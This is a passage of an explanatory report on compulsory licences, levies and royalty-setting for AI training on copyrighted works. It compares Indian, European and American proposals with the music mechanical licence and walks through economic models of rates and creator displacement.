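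### A judge disagrees with the committee

The committee did not decide whether training infringes Indian copyright law. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court considered that question in July 2026, in a lawsuit by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. He held provisionally that the training was "fair dealing", an exception that covers private or personal use, including research. As Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's articles while the case continued.

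Bansal and the committee agreed that developers can't negotiate with every owner. Bansal wrote that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if training needed licences from many sources, and concluded that OpenAI should not have to stop. The committee had concluded that developers should pay for a single licence covering everything. Because that plan needs no separate negotiations, Bansal's argument about cost doesn't count against it, but his ruling on fair dealing does, since developers have little reason to accept a paid licence for something the law already lets them do.

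Scaria had raised this problem before the ruling, arguing that statutory licences normally cover uses that would otherwise infringe, such as playing a song on the radio, and that a compulsory payment for lawful training would be a tax. The American mechanical licence is a partial answer to his objection, because Congress created the licence in 1909 together with songwriters' right over piano rolls. India's Parliament could do the same, but it would have to state that developers owe royalties even where fair dealing applies.

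Otherwise, the law could treat similar companies differently. The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that a developer that collects its own data may be able to rely on fair dealing, while a business that copies works to sell as datasets probably can't. Large developers would have a reason to collect their own data, which small ones can't afford to do.

The committee was due to publish a second paper, on who owns what AI systems produce, by February 2026. In October its members had not yet prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

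### Europe: a charge, a levy and a fund

The European Parliament wants copyright owners to keep the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution on AI and copyright, which asks the European Commission to act but doesn't change the law. The legal affairs committee had approved the text by 17 votes to 3. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) opposes giving developers a global licence to train in return for a flat payment. It calls for owners and developers to negotiate the price, with the Commission helping collecting societies to arrange voluntary licences in each industry.

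They also wanted to make it easier for owners to sue. If a developer failed to disclose its training data properly, courts would presume that the developer had used the owner's work unless it proved otherwise. The presumption would have helped Like Company, the Hungarian publisher that could not show that Google had trained on its articles.

Axel Voss, the German MEP who drafted the report, thought copyright owners needed money sooner. In its explanatory statement, he called for an immediate charge of 5% to 7% of global turnover until the EU had permanent rules. His colleagues only asked the Commission to examine payment for past uses.

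Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), a response to Voss's first draft, objected that he had not specified whose turnover he meant or from which activities. Suppose a technology company has annual revenue of $300 billion, including $10 billion from generative AI. A 5% charge on its total revenue would be $15 billion, which is more than its AI revenue, while the same charge on AI revenue alone would be $500 million.

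Mistral, a French AI developer, proposed a permanent but much smaller levy. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in the Financial Times that European developers faced confusing copyright laws while their American and Chinese rivals trained under permissive ones (Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe, says Mistral boss* (2026)). Every company selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay the levy. Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that the company suggested a rate of 1% to 1.5% of revenue.

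In return, Mistral AI wants developers to be free from liability for training on material "accessible on the web". Pirate libraries are accessible on the web too, so a law with that wording might protect a developer that had copied them, unless it also required lawful access. Mistral itself would benefit from this protection. In February 2026 the French news site Mediapart accused it of training on works such as *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs, but that so many copies of popular books appear online that it is hard to exclude them all.

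The levy would go into a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector, not to the owners of the works in the training data. A novelist whose books were used to train a model would not be paid for that use, but might get a grant to write another book. The fund would avoid nearly all the cost of tracing owners, but its payments would not depend on whose works were used.

Open Future's mechanism of November 2026 restores part of that link. A company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from selling access to models trained on publicly available content. Owners could no longer opt out of training on anything they had made public. Collecting societies would pass most of the money to creators and other owners, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to institutions such as libraries and public broadcasters. By contrast, the Indian plan pays only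 registered owners. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises this limit because models also learn from openly shared knowledge.

Creators could not sign away their claim to payment. This would prevent publishers from doing what record labels did with controlled composition clauses, which cut the statutory royalty for singers who wrote their own songs.

Owners could still keep work out of the scheme by putting it behind a paywall and licensing it privately. This might lead more owners to close their websites, a danger the Cyril Shroff Centre also sees in the Indian plan. Under Open Future's plan, chatbots that retrieve current articles would need the same permission as now, so a newspaper could leave its articles open to readers and still charge for retrieval.

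Researchers and open-source developers would pay nothing unless someone sold access to their models. Open Future defers some difficult questions, including how to count "deemed" access. A search company may use its model in its own product without selling access, so a charge on sales alone would presumably miss that use.

Open Future submitted the plan to a Commission consultation on how to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI developers to get copyrighted material. Open Future thinks ordinary licensing can't do both. Stricter opt-outs make data harder to get, while broader exceptions leave owners unpaid. It consulted Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs, among others.

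### How these plans differ from the mechanical licence

| | Mechanical licence for streaming | Indian committee | Mistral | Open Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Songs already released in the US | Any work the developer lawfully accesses | Material accessible on the web | Publicly available content |
| When the user pays | When it streams songs to US customers | When it earns money from a trained model | When it sells models in Europe | When it sells access to models in the EU |
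| Who collects | The MLC | CRCAT | A central European fund | A single EU fund |
| Who receives the money | Owners of the songs people played | Owners who register their works | New creative work and the cultural sector | Creators, other owners and public-interest institutions |
| How an owner can keep a work out | Never release it | Prevent lawful access | Keep it off the web | Put it behind a paywall or similar barrier |

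The mechanical licence requires payment for each use of a known song. The three AI plans instead charge for the developer's business as a whole, then either divide the money by a rule that doesn't count uses or spend it on something else.

The plans resemble the mechanical licence more closely in how an owner loses control. Like a songwriter who allows a first recording, a writer under Open Future's plan would give up the right to refuse by publishing an article on an open website. The writer could later put the article behind a paywall, but developers would presumably keep any copies they had already made.

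The Indian plan would legalise past training and charge for it, much as the US Congress in 2018 limited the liability of streaming services that paid what they owed. The European plans base payments on current sales, so a company would presumably pay for a model trained years ago as long as it was still selling that model. Those payments alone would not settle whether copyright owners could still sue over the original copying.

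### An American licence built on section 115

American proposals for a compulsory licence can start from section 115, the law that governs the mechanical licence. A developer would send one notice to a body like the MLC, report what it had trained on and pay a royalty set by the Copyright Royalty Board. Owners would register to collect their shares, and developers would pay the body's running costs. The Copyright Office opposes a compulsory licence for training.

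A statutory licence for AI training would be simplest to try in music, because the MLC already has a database of songs. But a developer building a music generator also wants recordings, which section 115 doesn't cover. If Congress copied that section closely, a start-up could use every song under the statute and still need permission from Universal, Sony and Warner to use their recordings, as on-demand streaming services do now.

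The law would also have to separate training from output. Section 115 lets a musician sell a new version of a whole song, but a training licence would presumably not let a chatbot reproduce memorised lyrics. The developer would need another licence or a reliable way to prevent this. If the training licence covered output too, a lyrics website that now pays publishers could get the same lyrics for less by presenting its product as a language model.

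The law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed a different compromise in 2024. Owners could demand that AI companies remove their works, and the companies would pay a levy to compensate owners who didn't. The Indian plan is similar but doesn't let owners opt out.

Congress has usually passed compulsory licences after the industries involved had worked out most of the terms themselves. In 2018 publishers and streaming services both supported the blanket licence, but AI developers and copyright owners have no such agreement yet. Some developers think courts will let them train for free, and the largest owners already sell licences at prices they negotiated, so both would give up something under a statute. Small owners have the most to gain because they have nobody to sign a deal for them, but they have little influence in Washington.

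A major court loss for either side could change this. If an appeals court ruled that training a chatbot on novels infringed copyright, developers facing billions of dollars in damages might want a compulsory licence as badly as streaming services did. If it ruled for the developers, copyright owners might accept any royalty, as publishers did after the piano-roll decision.

### A levy that technology overtook

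The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is the closest American precedent for a levy. Digital audio tape recorders could make perfect copies of music, and record labels feared people would stop buying albums. In 1989 the labels and the electronics companies agreed on technical limits to copying. Songwriters and publishers wanted money as well, and in 1990 a group of them sued Sony. The electronics companies then accepted a royalty, and Congress turned the compromise into law.

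Manufacturers and importers of digital recorders had to pay 2% of the wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a usual maximum of $8. Makers of blank digital tapes and discs paid 3%. Two-thirds of the money went to labels and performers and one-third to publishers and songwriters. The recorders also had to block copies of copies. In return, copyright owners could not sue consumers for making non-commercial copies of music at home.

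Congress had defined the devices narrowly, covering only recorders designed or marketed mainly for copying music, which left out computers. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that stored songs copied from a computer. The labels sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in 1999. It reasoned that a computer's hard drive holds programs and other files as well as music, so the Rio was not copying from a "digital musical recording" as the law defined one.

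An importer therefore owed $4 on a $200 tape recorder but nothing on a computer that could copy thousands of albums. People switched to computers and portable players, and the levy never became an important source of income for musicians.

An AI levy could fail in the same way if its definitions follow today's methods too closely. If a law charged companies for models trained on publicly available content, a company could train a new model entirely on text generated by an older model, then argue that it had copied no public content. To prevent this, the law would have to cover such models expressly or charge for all sales of generative AI, regardless of how the model was trained. A charge on all sales would be harder to avoid, but it would also apply to companies that had trained only on works they owned or licensed.

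Charging a percentage of revenue is safer than charging for a device because revenue grows with the business, but percentage fees invite disputes over bundles like Spotify's.

### What international treaties allow

The main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, expressly allows the mechanical licence. Once a songwriter has authorised a first recording, a country may let others record the song without permission, as long as the songwriter receives fair payment. The treaty has another clause for broadcasting, but none for copying books, articles or pictures to train AI.

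Other limits on the right to copy must pass the three-step test. A country may allow copying only in "certain special cases", the copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and it must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's rules contain a similar test, which governments can enforce against each other.

A licence covering every published work and every commercial model seems unlikely to count as a special case. In 2000 a trade panel ruled against an American exemption for playing broadcast music in bars, restaurants and shops, partly because it covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and kept the exemption. A country that fails the test may therefore find it cheaper to pay than to change its law, though the sums at stake in AI would be much larger.

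It is harder to judge whether a statutory licence would conflict with the normal exploitation of books. HarperCollins has sold training licences, so publishers can argue that selling them is now an ordinary way to earn money from books. Alsup and Chhabria rejected a similar argument about lost licence fees as circular.

Payment helps most with the requirement not to harm authors unreasonably. The diplomats who adopted the test for copying in 1967 thought, for example, that a country might let businesses make a fairly large number of photocopies if it made them pay authors fairly. A training royalty would be more likely than a free exception to meet this requirement, provided that the money reached the authors. Mistral's fund might never pay an author whose work a developer had used, so it is weaker than CRCAT on this point.

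Szpunar's view is that the EU's text and data mining exception can cover AI training. Even if the EU's highest court agrees, that would not settle whether a compulsory licence is acceptable, because copyright owners can opt out of commercial mining but not of the proposed Indian licence.

A pure tax on AI companies would avoid the problem because it would not limit anyone's copyright. Mistral's proposal would not, because Mistral also wants protection from copyright claims. Berne doesn't stop a country from limiting its own authors' rights, so Congress could apply a compulsory licence to American works alone. Developers would then have to separate American works from foreign ones in datasets that often don't even record the owner.

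The treaty also forbids countries from making foreign authors complete formalities, such as registration, before they can exercise their rights. India could answer that it would use its registry only to decide where to send the money. But a foreign author who had never heard of the registry would still go unpaid, much as if registration were a condition of the right.

### Training in another country

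A country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within that country. This caused little trouble for the mechanical licence, because even a foreign streaming service delivers songs to listeners inside the country. But an AI developer can do all its copying in one country and sell the finished model in another without sending the copied books across the border.

The ANI case depends partly on this. Bansal held that Indian law applied because OpenAI had accessed ANI's articles from India. In November 2026 OpenAI asked the Delhi High Court to overturn that finding, arguing that merely accessing an article doesn't infringe copyright and that its training took place on servers abroad (Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026)). ANI replied that training begins when OpenAI takes material from its website in India. The court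 scheduled the appeal for December 5. If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers may be unable to sue in India over foreign training, even if higher courts reject the fair dealing defence.

The Cyril Shroff Centre thinks the committee's licence would have the same gap. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, including $500 million in India, and the royalty is 1%. If the developer trains in India, it owes $100 million, because the royalty applies to global revenue. If it trains abroad, it may owe nothing and can still sell in India. A royalty on Indian sales, wherever the training took place, would bring in $5 million and give the developer no reason to train abroad.

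Mistral and Open Future both solve this by charging companies that sell in Europe, regardless of where they trained. Open Future's plan counts only EU revenue. If 20 countries each took 5% of the revenue a developer earned within their borders, the total could not exceed 5% of its global revenue, but if each took 5% of its global revenue, the developer would have nothing left. More than a few governments would therefore find it difficult to copy Voss's charge on global turnover.

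The EU already uses access to its market to influence training elsewhere. Its AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. According to the act's introduction, this requirement should apply wherever the training took place. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* describes this as a strategy to extend European opt-outs to other regions.

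The Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted to go further and bar models from the European market if their developers had not followed EU copyright law, even when training abroad. A ban would be a much stronger threat than a lawsuit, but it would also affect European customers, and regulators would have to find out what a foreign company had copied. With a levy on sales, they would only need to know what the company sold in Europe and whether the law covered its model.

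## Setting a royalty for AI training

Even with a levy on sales, someone has to decide whose sales count and what percentage to charge. For songs, the Copyright Royalty Board can draw on private contracts, company accounts and decades of earlier rates, but a board for AI training would have much less evidence.

### What to charge for

A royalty could depend on a developer's revenue, the number of works or tokens it copies, the computing power it uses for training, or the output it sells.

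| Basis | Can a regulator measure it? | How could a developer pay less? | What would a small developer face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Fairly easily, from accounts | Bundle AI with other products, or give it away | A bill that grows with sales but ignores losses |
| Works or tokens copied | Only with access to the training data | Under-report, or train on another model's output | A large bill before the first sale |
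| Computing power | Fairly easily, from records of chips and cloud services | Adapt a model that someone else trained | A smaller bill than its rivals', but also before the first sale |
| Output sold | Easily for songs made on a website, hardly at all for models people run themselves | Sell the model instead of its output | A bill that grows with use |

Suppose a law charged $1 for every million tokens copied. Training on the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would cost $15 million, and a 130,000-token novel would earn 13 cents. A company with $10 billion in sales could easily pay the $15 million, but a start-up with $1 million in sales couldn't. The charge would also give developers a reason to leave works out of the training data. A royalty based on sales wouldn't, because adding another novel would cost nothing extra.

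Computing power is a poor guide to how much a developer relies on other people's work. If royalties were based on it, a company that trains for months on its own recordings would owe more than one that spends a weekend training an existing music model to imitate a songwriter. A charge on output suits a music generator, because the developer can count the songs it makes. It suits a chatbot less well, because the same subscriber may ask for both a poem and help with a spreadsheet.

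Turnover has the fewest problems as a royalty base. In *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report for the French culture ministry's copyright council, Farchy and Blain (2025) recommend looking at revenue from selling AI services, since developing a model earns nothing by itself. They would include companies that build products on other developers' models. They also argue that a company shouldn't escape payment by giving its service away.

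Including these companies risks charging the royalty twice on the same money. Suppose a software company pays a developer $2 million for access to a model and charges law firms $10 million for a product built on it. At a 2% royalty, the developer owes $40,000 and the software company owes $200,000, so both pay on the same $2 million. If the software company can deduct what it paid the developer, it owes $160,000, and the total falls from $240,000 to $200,000.

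A single percentage would set the same rate for an insurance company's chatbot and a song generator. Farchy and Blain propose three levels of payment. The level would be lowest for general models, higher for specialised cultural models that don't compete with human work, and highest for those that do. The French music society SACEM already charges a discotheque a higher share of its revenue than a hairdresser who plays background music.

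They advise against basing prices on how the developer uses the data. The same articles are worth more for fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task, than for general training. A developer could buy them at the lower price for general training and then use them for fine-tuning, and the owner would probably never know.

A board could also exempt the first few million dollars of revenue to protect small developers. It would have to combine the revenue of companies under the same owner, or a large developer could split itself into many small ones.

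### The benchmark problem

Rate judges usually start from benchmarks. For AI, the obvious benchmarks are the licensing deals developers have already signed, but both sides negotiated them without knowing whether the developer legally needed permission.

This uncertainty can push prices in either direction. Suppose permission to train on an archive is worth $10 million to a developer if the law requires it, and the developer sees a 40% chance that courts will rule that it does. The developer will pay up to $4 million, which is too low for a statute that makes payment compulsory. But if losing in court would also cost it $50 million in damages for past copying, it will pay up to $24 million for a deal that covers both the permission and the past copying, which is too high. To correct for this, judges would need to know what each side expected to happen in court, which companies rarely disclose.

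The judges would also have to subtract the part of a deal's price that covers access to the material, because a statutory licence would let developers copy it but would not necessarily give them the files.

Even a pure training licence may be a bad guide to the price of other works. HarperCollins's fee of $5,000 for a book of 130,000 tokens comes to nearly 4 cents a token. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $577 billion. Farchy and Blain cite a sample of 58 Shutterstock contributors who received an average of 0.78 cents per image every six months, a rate at which the two billion images behind Stable Diffusion would cost $15.6 million for half a year. Both prices may be fair for the works they cover, but a judge could not use either to work out what an ordinary web page is worth.

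Large owners could also sign inflated deals to use as evidence, as record labels did before the first internet radio decision. Bostoen's *Putting a Price on AI Training Data* lists market power among the obstacles to setting a price. Existing law has several models for handling it, including bargaining codes and the rules for negotiating over patents that a technical standard requires.

Economists often value something without a market price at what it cost to produce. An IMF article (2025) points out that data has no explicit cost, because people create much of it as a by-product of other activities. A novel does take its author months or years of work, but readers pay for it too, so a judge would still have to decide how much of the cost of that work AI companies should cover.

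Another approach is to ask how many customers would leave if the works weren't there. Consultants used this method to estimate what Google should pay the Swiss press for showing its content in search results. They started with 1 billion francs of search revenue and attributed 55% to searches for news and similar information. An experiment suggested that 70% of that revenue depended on press content, which left 385 million francs. The consultants assigned publishers 40% of this, or 154 million francs. Repeating the experiment for a chatbot would require training a comparable model without the protected works. The 40% share is still a judgement about how to divide the money.

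Farchy and Blain find no economic formula behind the shares of revenue that cultural industries pay. Custom and bargaining power explain why book authors receive about 10% of bookshop revenue on average, while Spotify passes on roughly 70% of its revenue to the music business.

### A royalty that pays for new works

A board could instead ask what the royalty should achieve. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, addresses that question with a model that separates existing works from new ones. Paying for existing works can't add to their number, so the reason to pay, in this model, is to keep new works coming, because old ones become less useful to AI as the world changes.

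The first equation turns works into value, meaning the most that any user would pay for AI:

Value = stock of works × (share available for training)^2.88 × (freshness)^0.5

Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone stale, up to a maximum of 1. If 10% of all works are unavailable, value falls by 26%. If there are 21.4% fewer new works than needed, value falls by 11%.

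The price of AI depends on this value, on competition between AI companies (from 0 to 1), and on the royalty as a share of sales:

Price = value × (1 − competition) ÷ (1 − competition × royalty)

The royalties go into a pool, which pays for works that creators would otherwise not make:

Pool = sales × royalty × (1 − administrative share)

Cost to cover = cost per work × (new works needed − new works creators would make anyway)

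The best royalty is the lowest one that covers this cost. A higher royalty makes AI more expensive without making it any better. Peukert compares policies by their total benefit:

Total benefit = users' gain + AI companies' income + creators' income − cost of the extra works − administration

Users' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The study takes its numbers from several sources, mostly American.

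| Assumption | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price any user would pay, and how steeply demand falls | 404 and 834 | An experiment that offered Americans money to give up AI |
| Competition between AI companies | 0.988 | Chosen to match a US users' gain of about $97 billion and revenue of about $2.25 billion |
| Fall in new works without payment | 21.4% | Uploads to the photo site Unsplash after it released pictures for AI research |
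| Cost of a new work | $1.64 | An estimate for producing a song |
| Works that go stale | 1.5% a month | Estimates that training data loses half its usefulness in three to five years |
| Exponent for freshness | 0.5 | Peukert's judgement |
| Exponent for missing works | 2.88 | The range of images in LAION, a large public dataset |
| Owners who act when nobody pays them | 0.07% opt in, 2% opt out | The same dataset |
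| Administration | 10% of royalties | The average of 19 European collecting societies |

Peukert then simulates four policies, one of them with two levels of bargaining power.

| Policy | Works developers can use | Payment | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those owners withdraw | None | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
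| Licensing market, terms that suit creators best | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $63.6 billion |
| Statutory licence at the best rate | All | Set by a public authority | $98.8 billion |

The statutory licence comes out ahead by about $14 billion, but creators would have good reason to oppose it. Their $2.2 billion in royalties leaves them with $3 million after the cost of the extra works, compared with about $32 billion in the licensing market with equal bargaining power. Users gain $96.7 billion under the statutory licence and $54.9 billion in the market.

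Peukert warns that the results illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

### What drives Peukert's result

Peukert describes the best royalty as modest, but the simulation implies a royalty of about half of AI sales. Administration costs $243 million, or 10% of royalties, so royalties total $2.43 billion before that deduction. AI companies keep another $2.3 billion.

Such a high rate does little harm in the model because, without a royalty, AI sells for only 1.2% of the highest price any user would pay. The royalty roughly doubles the price, but only about 1% of users leave. The rate needed to raise the same pool also depends on the size of the industry. If AI sales were $50 billion, a royalty of about 5% would be enough.

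The simulated licensing market does worse than the statutory licence because its price is too high. Royalties of about $38 billion take 97% of AI sales, compared with the 70% that Spotify passes on, and drive away roughly a quarter of users. If owners settled for half of sales, the market would do about as well as the statutory licence. Peukert writes that such markets suffer from bargaining costs and missing works, but the simulated market has nearly every work, because the equation for owners' decisions implies that about 99% would opt in at a royalty of just 3%. The simulation is therefore better evidence against powerful sellers than against bargaining itself.

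The case against a free exception depends on how much AI's usefulness relies on new works. With the exponent for this effect at 0.5, a 21.4% shortfall in new works reduces AI's total benefit to society by about a fifth, because less useful AI attracts fewer users and each of them gains less. If the exponent were 0.05, the exception would produce about $99 billion and come out slightly ahead. Peukert accepts that the exponent is hard to measure and varies by field, since news goes out of date within days while a good novel may be useful for decades.

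The cost of new works is also uncertain. The $1.64 figure is far below what most professionals spend on a song, let alone a book. The study also takes its 1.5% staleness rate from monthly data but reports benefits per year. If the $2.2 billion pays for only one month of new works, a full year would cost about $26 billion. That is more than the roughly $21 billion that restoring the missing works is worth in the model, so a free exception would then be the better policy.

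Peukert also assumes that the pool's money produces new works. Four studies of stock-photo platforms found that creators contributed less after AI arrived or after their work became training data, and several put the drop at about 20%. None could establish that money was the reason, so payment might not reverse it. A licence modelled on section 115 would also pay the owners of old works, including publishers and authors' heirs, who may not spend the money on new ones.

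The model includes the benefits of AI but not the pleasure people get from reading the new books. Including that pleasure would strengthen the case for paying. The model also omits legal considerations, as Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes. Other models support different policies. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that letting courts decide after the fact, as they do with fair use, can produce a higher expected benefit than traditional copyright rules.

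### How wrong the rate can be

Peukert concludes that setting the royalty slightly above the best rate does little harm, while setting it too low does more, because creators make fewer works and AI becomes less useful. The study gives formulas for the margin of error but no percentages. If its equations are applied to the simulated case, where the best rate is about 50%, a 75% royalty would produce a total benefit of roughly $97 billion, and a 25% royalty would produce roughly $85 billion, about the same as the licensing market. The royalty would have to rise to about 97% before the total benefit fell to the market's level.

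The study therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side and review the rate regularly. By that reasoning, Congress made the more harmful mistake, setting the rate too low, when it left the mechanical royalty at two cents for decades. But the room for error shrinks if a few companies dominate AI, if administration is expensive, or if new works cost more to make. A board that doesn't know these things can't be sure whether its rate is too high or too low.

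### When payment costs creators their customers

Peukert's model leaves out competition between AI and the people whose work it was trained on. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) focus on that competition in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. They model a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells pictures by two photographers alongside AI pictures made by a system trained on their work. One photographer's pictures are better than the other's. The platform sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for AI pictures.

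Suppose first that the platform pays nothing for training. Photographers must allow it if they want to sell on the site, and they earn money only from their own pictures. A weaker photographer whose sales don't cover the cost of staying will leave, and the AI will get worse without those pictures to train on. To prevent this, the platform keeps the price of human pictures low enough for the weaker photographer to sell some.

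Now suppose the law makes the platform share its AI revenue with photographers who allow training, and lets them opt out. The weaker photographer's share covers the cost of staying even with no sales, so the platform no longer needs to protect that photographer's sales. It raises the price of human pictures, and more customers choose AI. Both photographers still allow training, because if they opted out they would lose their share of AI revenue without winning customers back.

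The table uses one set of values from the paper, scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars. Photographers receive 30% of the revenue from their own pictures. Under the second policy, they also split 30% of the AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for training | Payment with opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 349 | 75 |
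| Customers of the weaker photographer | 49 | 0 |
| AI customers | 602 | 925 |
| Better photographer's income | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $52 | $763 |
| Platform's income | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain | $621 | $28 |

The weaker photographer sells nothing but earns almost 15 times as much. The AI is no better or cheaper than before. After subtracting the photographers' costs, the total benefit rises by about 5%, because an AI picture can match each customer's taste exactly. But customers lose almost all their gain, because human pictures cost more and the platform charges AI users everything the picture is worth to them.

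As AI improves, the platform that pays photographers for training keeps raising the price of human pictures until nobody buys them. The platform that doesn't pay for training leaves the price alone because it still needs the photographers to stay. In this example, the platform earns less when it pays for training, so it would pay only if the law required it. If photographers' costs were higher, it could prefer to pay, because keeping them through sales would cost more.

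The result weakens if customers have to work hard to get the picture they want from the AI, because the weaker photographer can then win some of them back. It also depends on how the platform divides the money. If it paid photographers according to how much their work improved the AI, someone whose pictures added very little might earn too little to stay.

The model fits a streaming service with its own music generator much better than it fits a statutory licence for the open web. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels, so it couldn't raise that price to steer readers towards ChatGPT. Novelists also couldn't withdraw their books from training under a compulsory licence, whereas in the model the threat of withdrawal protects the weaker photographer's sales. Even on the open web, though, a training royalty could support a writer's income while the writer loses readers, and someone who writes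 in order to be read may not care equally about income and readers.

The effect also depends on whether the platform sells its own AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where creators choose between making content themselves and generating it with AI for free. Without intervention, most use AI, which produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. Paying extra for valuable work leads more creators to make it themselves and raises the platform's profit. But paying by volume may encourage people to upload large amounts of AI-generated material. A statutory fund that paid a fixed sum per work would have the same problem.

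### One turnover at two rates

Suppose an AI developer has 40 million subscribers who each pay $250 a year, for a turnover of $10 billion. A low royalty might be 1%, the bottom of the range that Mistral suggested for its levy. A high one might be 15%, close to the headline rate that American streaming services pay for songs. Axel Voss's proposal of 5% to 7% falls in between.

| | 1% royalty | 15% royalty |
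|---|---|---|
| Royalty | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Left after 10% for administration | $90 million | $1.35 billion |
| Subscription price that would leave the developer $250 after the royalty | $252.53 | $294.12 |
| Payment per book if only 500,000 books share the pool equally | $180 | $2,700 |
| Payment for a 130,000-token novel if 15 trillion tokens share it by length | 78 cents | $11.70 |

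If the developer makes a $500 million profit before the royalty and keeps its price at $250, the lower rate would take a fifth of that profit and the higher rate would turn it into a $1 billion loss. The developer would probably raise its price instead, so subscribers would pay much of the royalty, as they do in Peukert's model.

HarperCollins's three-year fee comes to about $1,670 a year for each book. If only books shared the pool, the 15% royalty would pay more than that, and the 1% royalty would pay about a ninth of it. But a novelist would earn far more from a 1% royalty reserved for books than from a 15% royalty that also covered the rest of the web.

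## The right to refuse, and licences that keep part of it

A royalty doesn't help a writer who doesn't want a machine trained on their books. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public whether Congress should create a compulsory licence for AI training, and most people who addressed the question opposed it or had doubts. Copyright owners wanted to keep their right to refuse, while technology companies argued that they didn't need a licence. In May 2025 the Office advised letting the licensing market develop on its own. If the market fails for particular kinds of work, the Office would rather try a collective licence that owners can opt out of than a compulsory one.

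### What owners fear losing

The National Music Publishers' Association called compulsory licensing "an extreme remedy" because owners would no longer choose who used their works, how, or at what price. Two record label associations expected it to bring "below-market royalty rates" and extra administrative costs. The Authors Guild saw no sign that the market for AI licences had failed or was likely to.

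A statute could address part of the complaint about control by attaching conditions to the licence. Section 115 doesn't let a cover change a song's basic melody, and a training licence could forbid using a model to imitate a living singer's voice. But such conditions would not satisfy a songwriter who objects to the company itself, perhaps because it also sells to the military. The Office also points out that the price some owners will accept may depend on how much control they keep. A licence that took away that control might need a higher royalty to leave them equally well off.

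The person who objects to a licence doesn't always have the right to refuse it. If a record label holds that right for a singer, it can accept a deal against the singer's wishes. In June 2026, performers' organisations across the Nordic countries complained that record companies were making AI deals behind closed doors without them, as Sanganee reported in *Nordisk kunstnerfront* (2026).

The history of the two-cent royalty supports the fear of low rates. A statutory rate can also lower prices even when it matches the average negotiated price. Suppose two catalogues would sell for $4 million and $8 million in free negotiation, and the board sets $6 million for each. The first owner can still accept $4 million if the developer won't pay $6 million, but the second can't get $8 million because the developer can pay the statutory rate instead. The average price falls from $6 million to $5 million.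 But free-market prices can also be too high, as the rate judges found when they examined what the labels charged for internet radio.

The claim that the market works is strongest for music and stock photography. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists deals as evidence of a growing market, and some developers have trained models entirely on licensed or public-domain works. Fairly Trained, which certifies models trained without unlicensed copyrighted work, has certified more music models than any other kind. *National Music Publishers’ Association Comments in Response to the Notice of Inquiry*, by Aguirre, Sorensen and Sunray, cites a paper in which Meta reported that its MusicGen model, trained on a smaller set of licensed music, outperformed competitors trained on unlicensed music.

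None of this shows that a developer could license forum posts or abandoned blogs, and the Office accepts that such gaps remain. It also thinks the legal uncertainty distorts the market, leading some developers to buy licences they may not need and others to buy none because they expect to win in court. The Office reached its conclusions a month before the first two rulings on generative AI, so it had little evidence of how the market would behave under settled law.

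Congress has accepted weaker evidence of market failure before. In 1976 it gave cable television companies a compulsory licence because it thought they couldn't reasonably negotiate with the owners of every programme they retransmitted. The same reasoning could apply to the open web. The Copyright Office replies that a compulsory licence is hard to repeal once an industry depends on it. In 1988, for example, Congress created a licence for satellite television that a House report described as "temporary, transitional", then kept renewing it for about thirty years.

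### What one refusal can achieve

The right to refuse seems more necessary for AI training than for covers. A songwriter earns a royalty from a cover that competes with the original, but not from a competing AI song, and a payment for training may not make up for the lost income.

However, one composer's refusal rarely prevents the loss of commissions. Suppose 1,000 composers of background music each earn $20,000 a year. A developer offers each of them $500 a year to train a model on their work, and the model will cost each of the 1,000 composers $5,000 a year in lost commissions. The developer needs only 600 of them to build it.

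A composer who refuses while 600 others accept still loses $5,000 and doesn't get the $500. Each composer therefore has a reason to accept, even though they all end up $4,500 worse off. A compulsory licence at $500 would have the same result. Similarly, photographers in Luo and colleagues' model allow training because opting out would not win their customers back.

If the composers could bargain as a group, they would refuse anything below $5,000 each. But competitors who agree on a price may break antitrust law. The Office notes that American courts have allowed collective licences with safeguards, such as letting users still make direct deals with individual owners. That safeguard would let the developer bypass the group and sign up 600 composers one at a time. The Office has asked the Department of Justice for guidance, including on whether an antitrust exemption would help.

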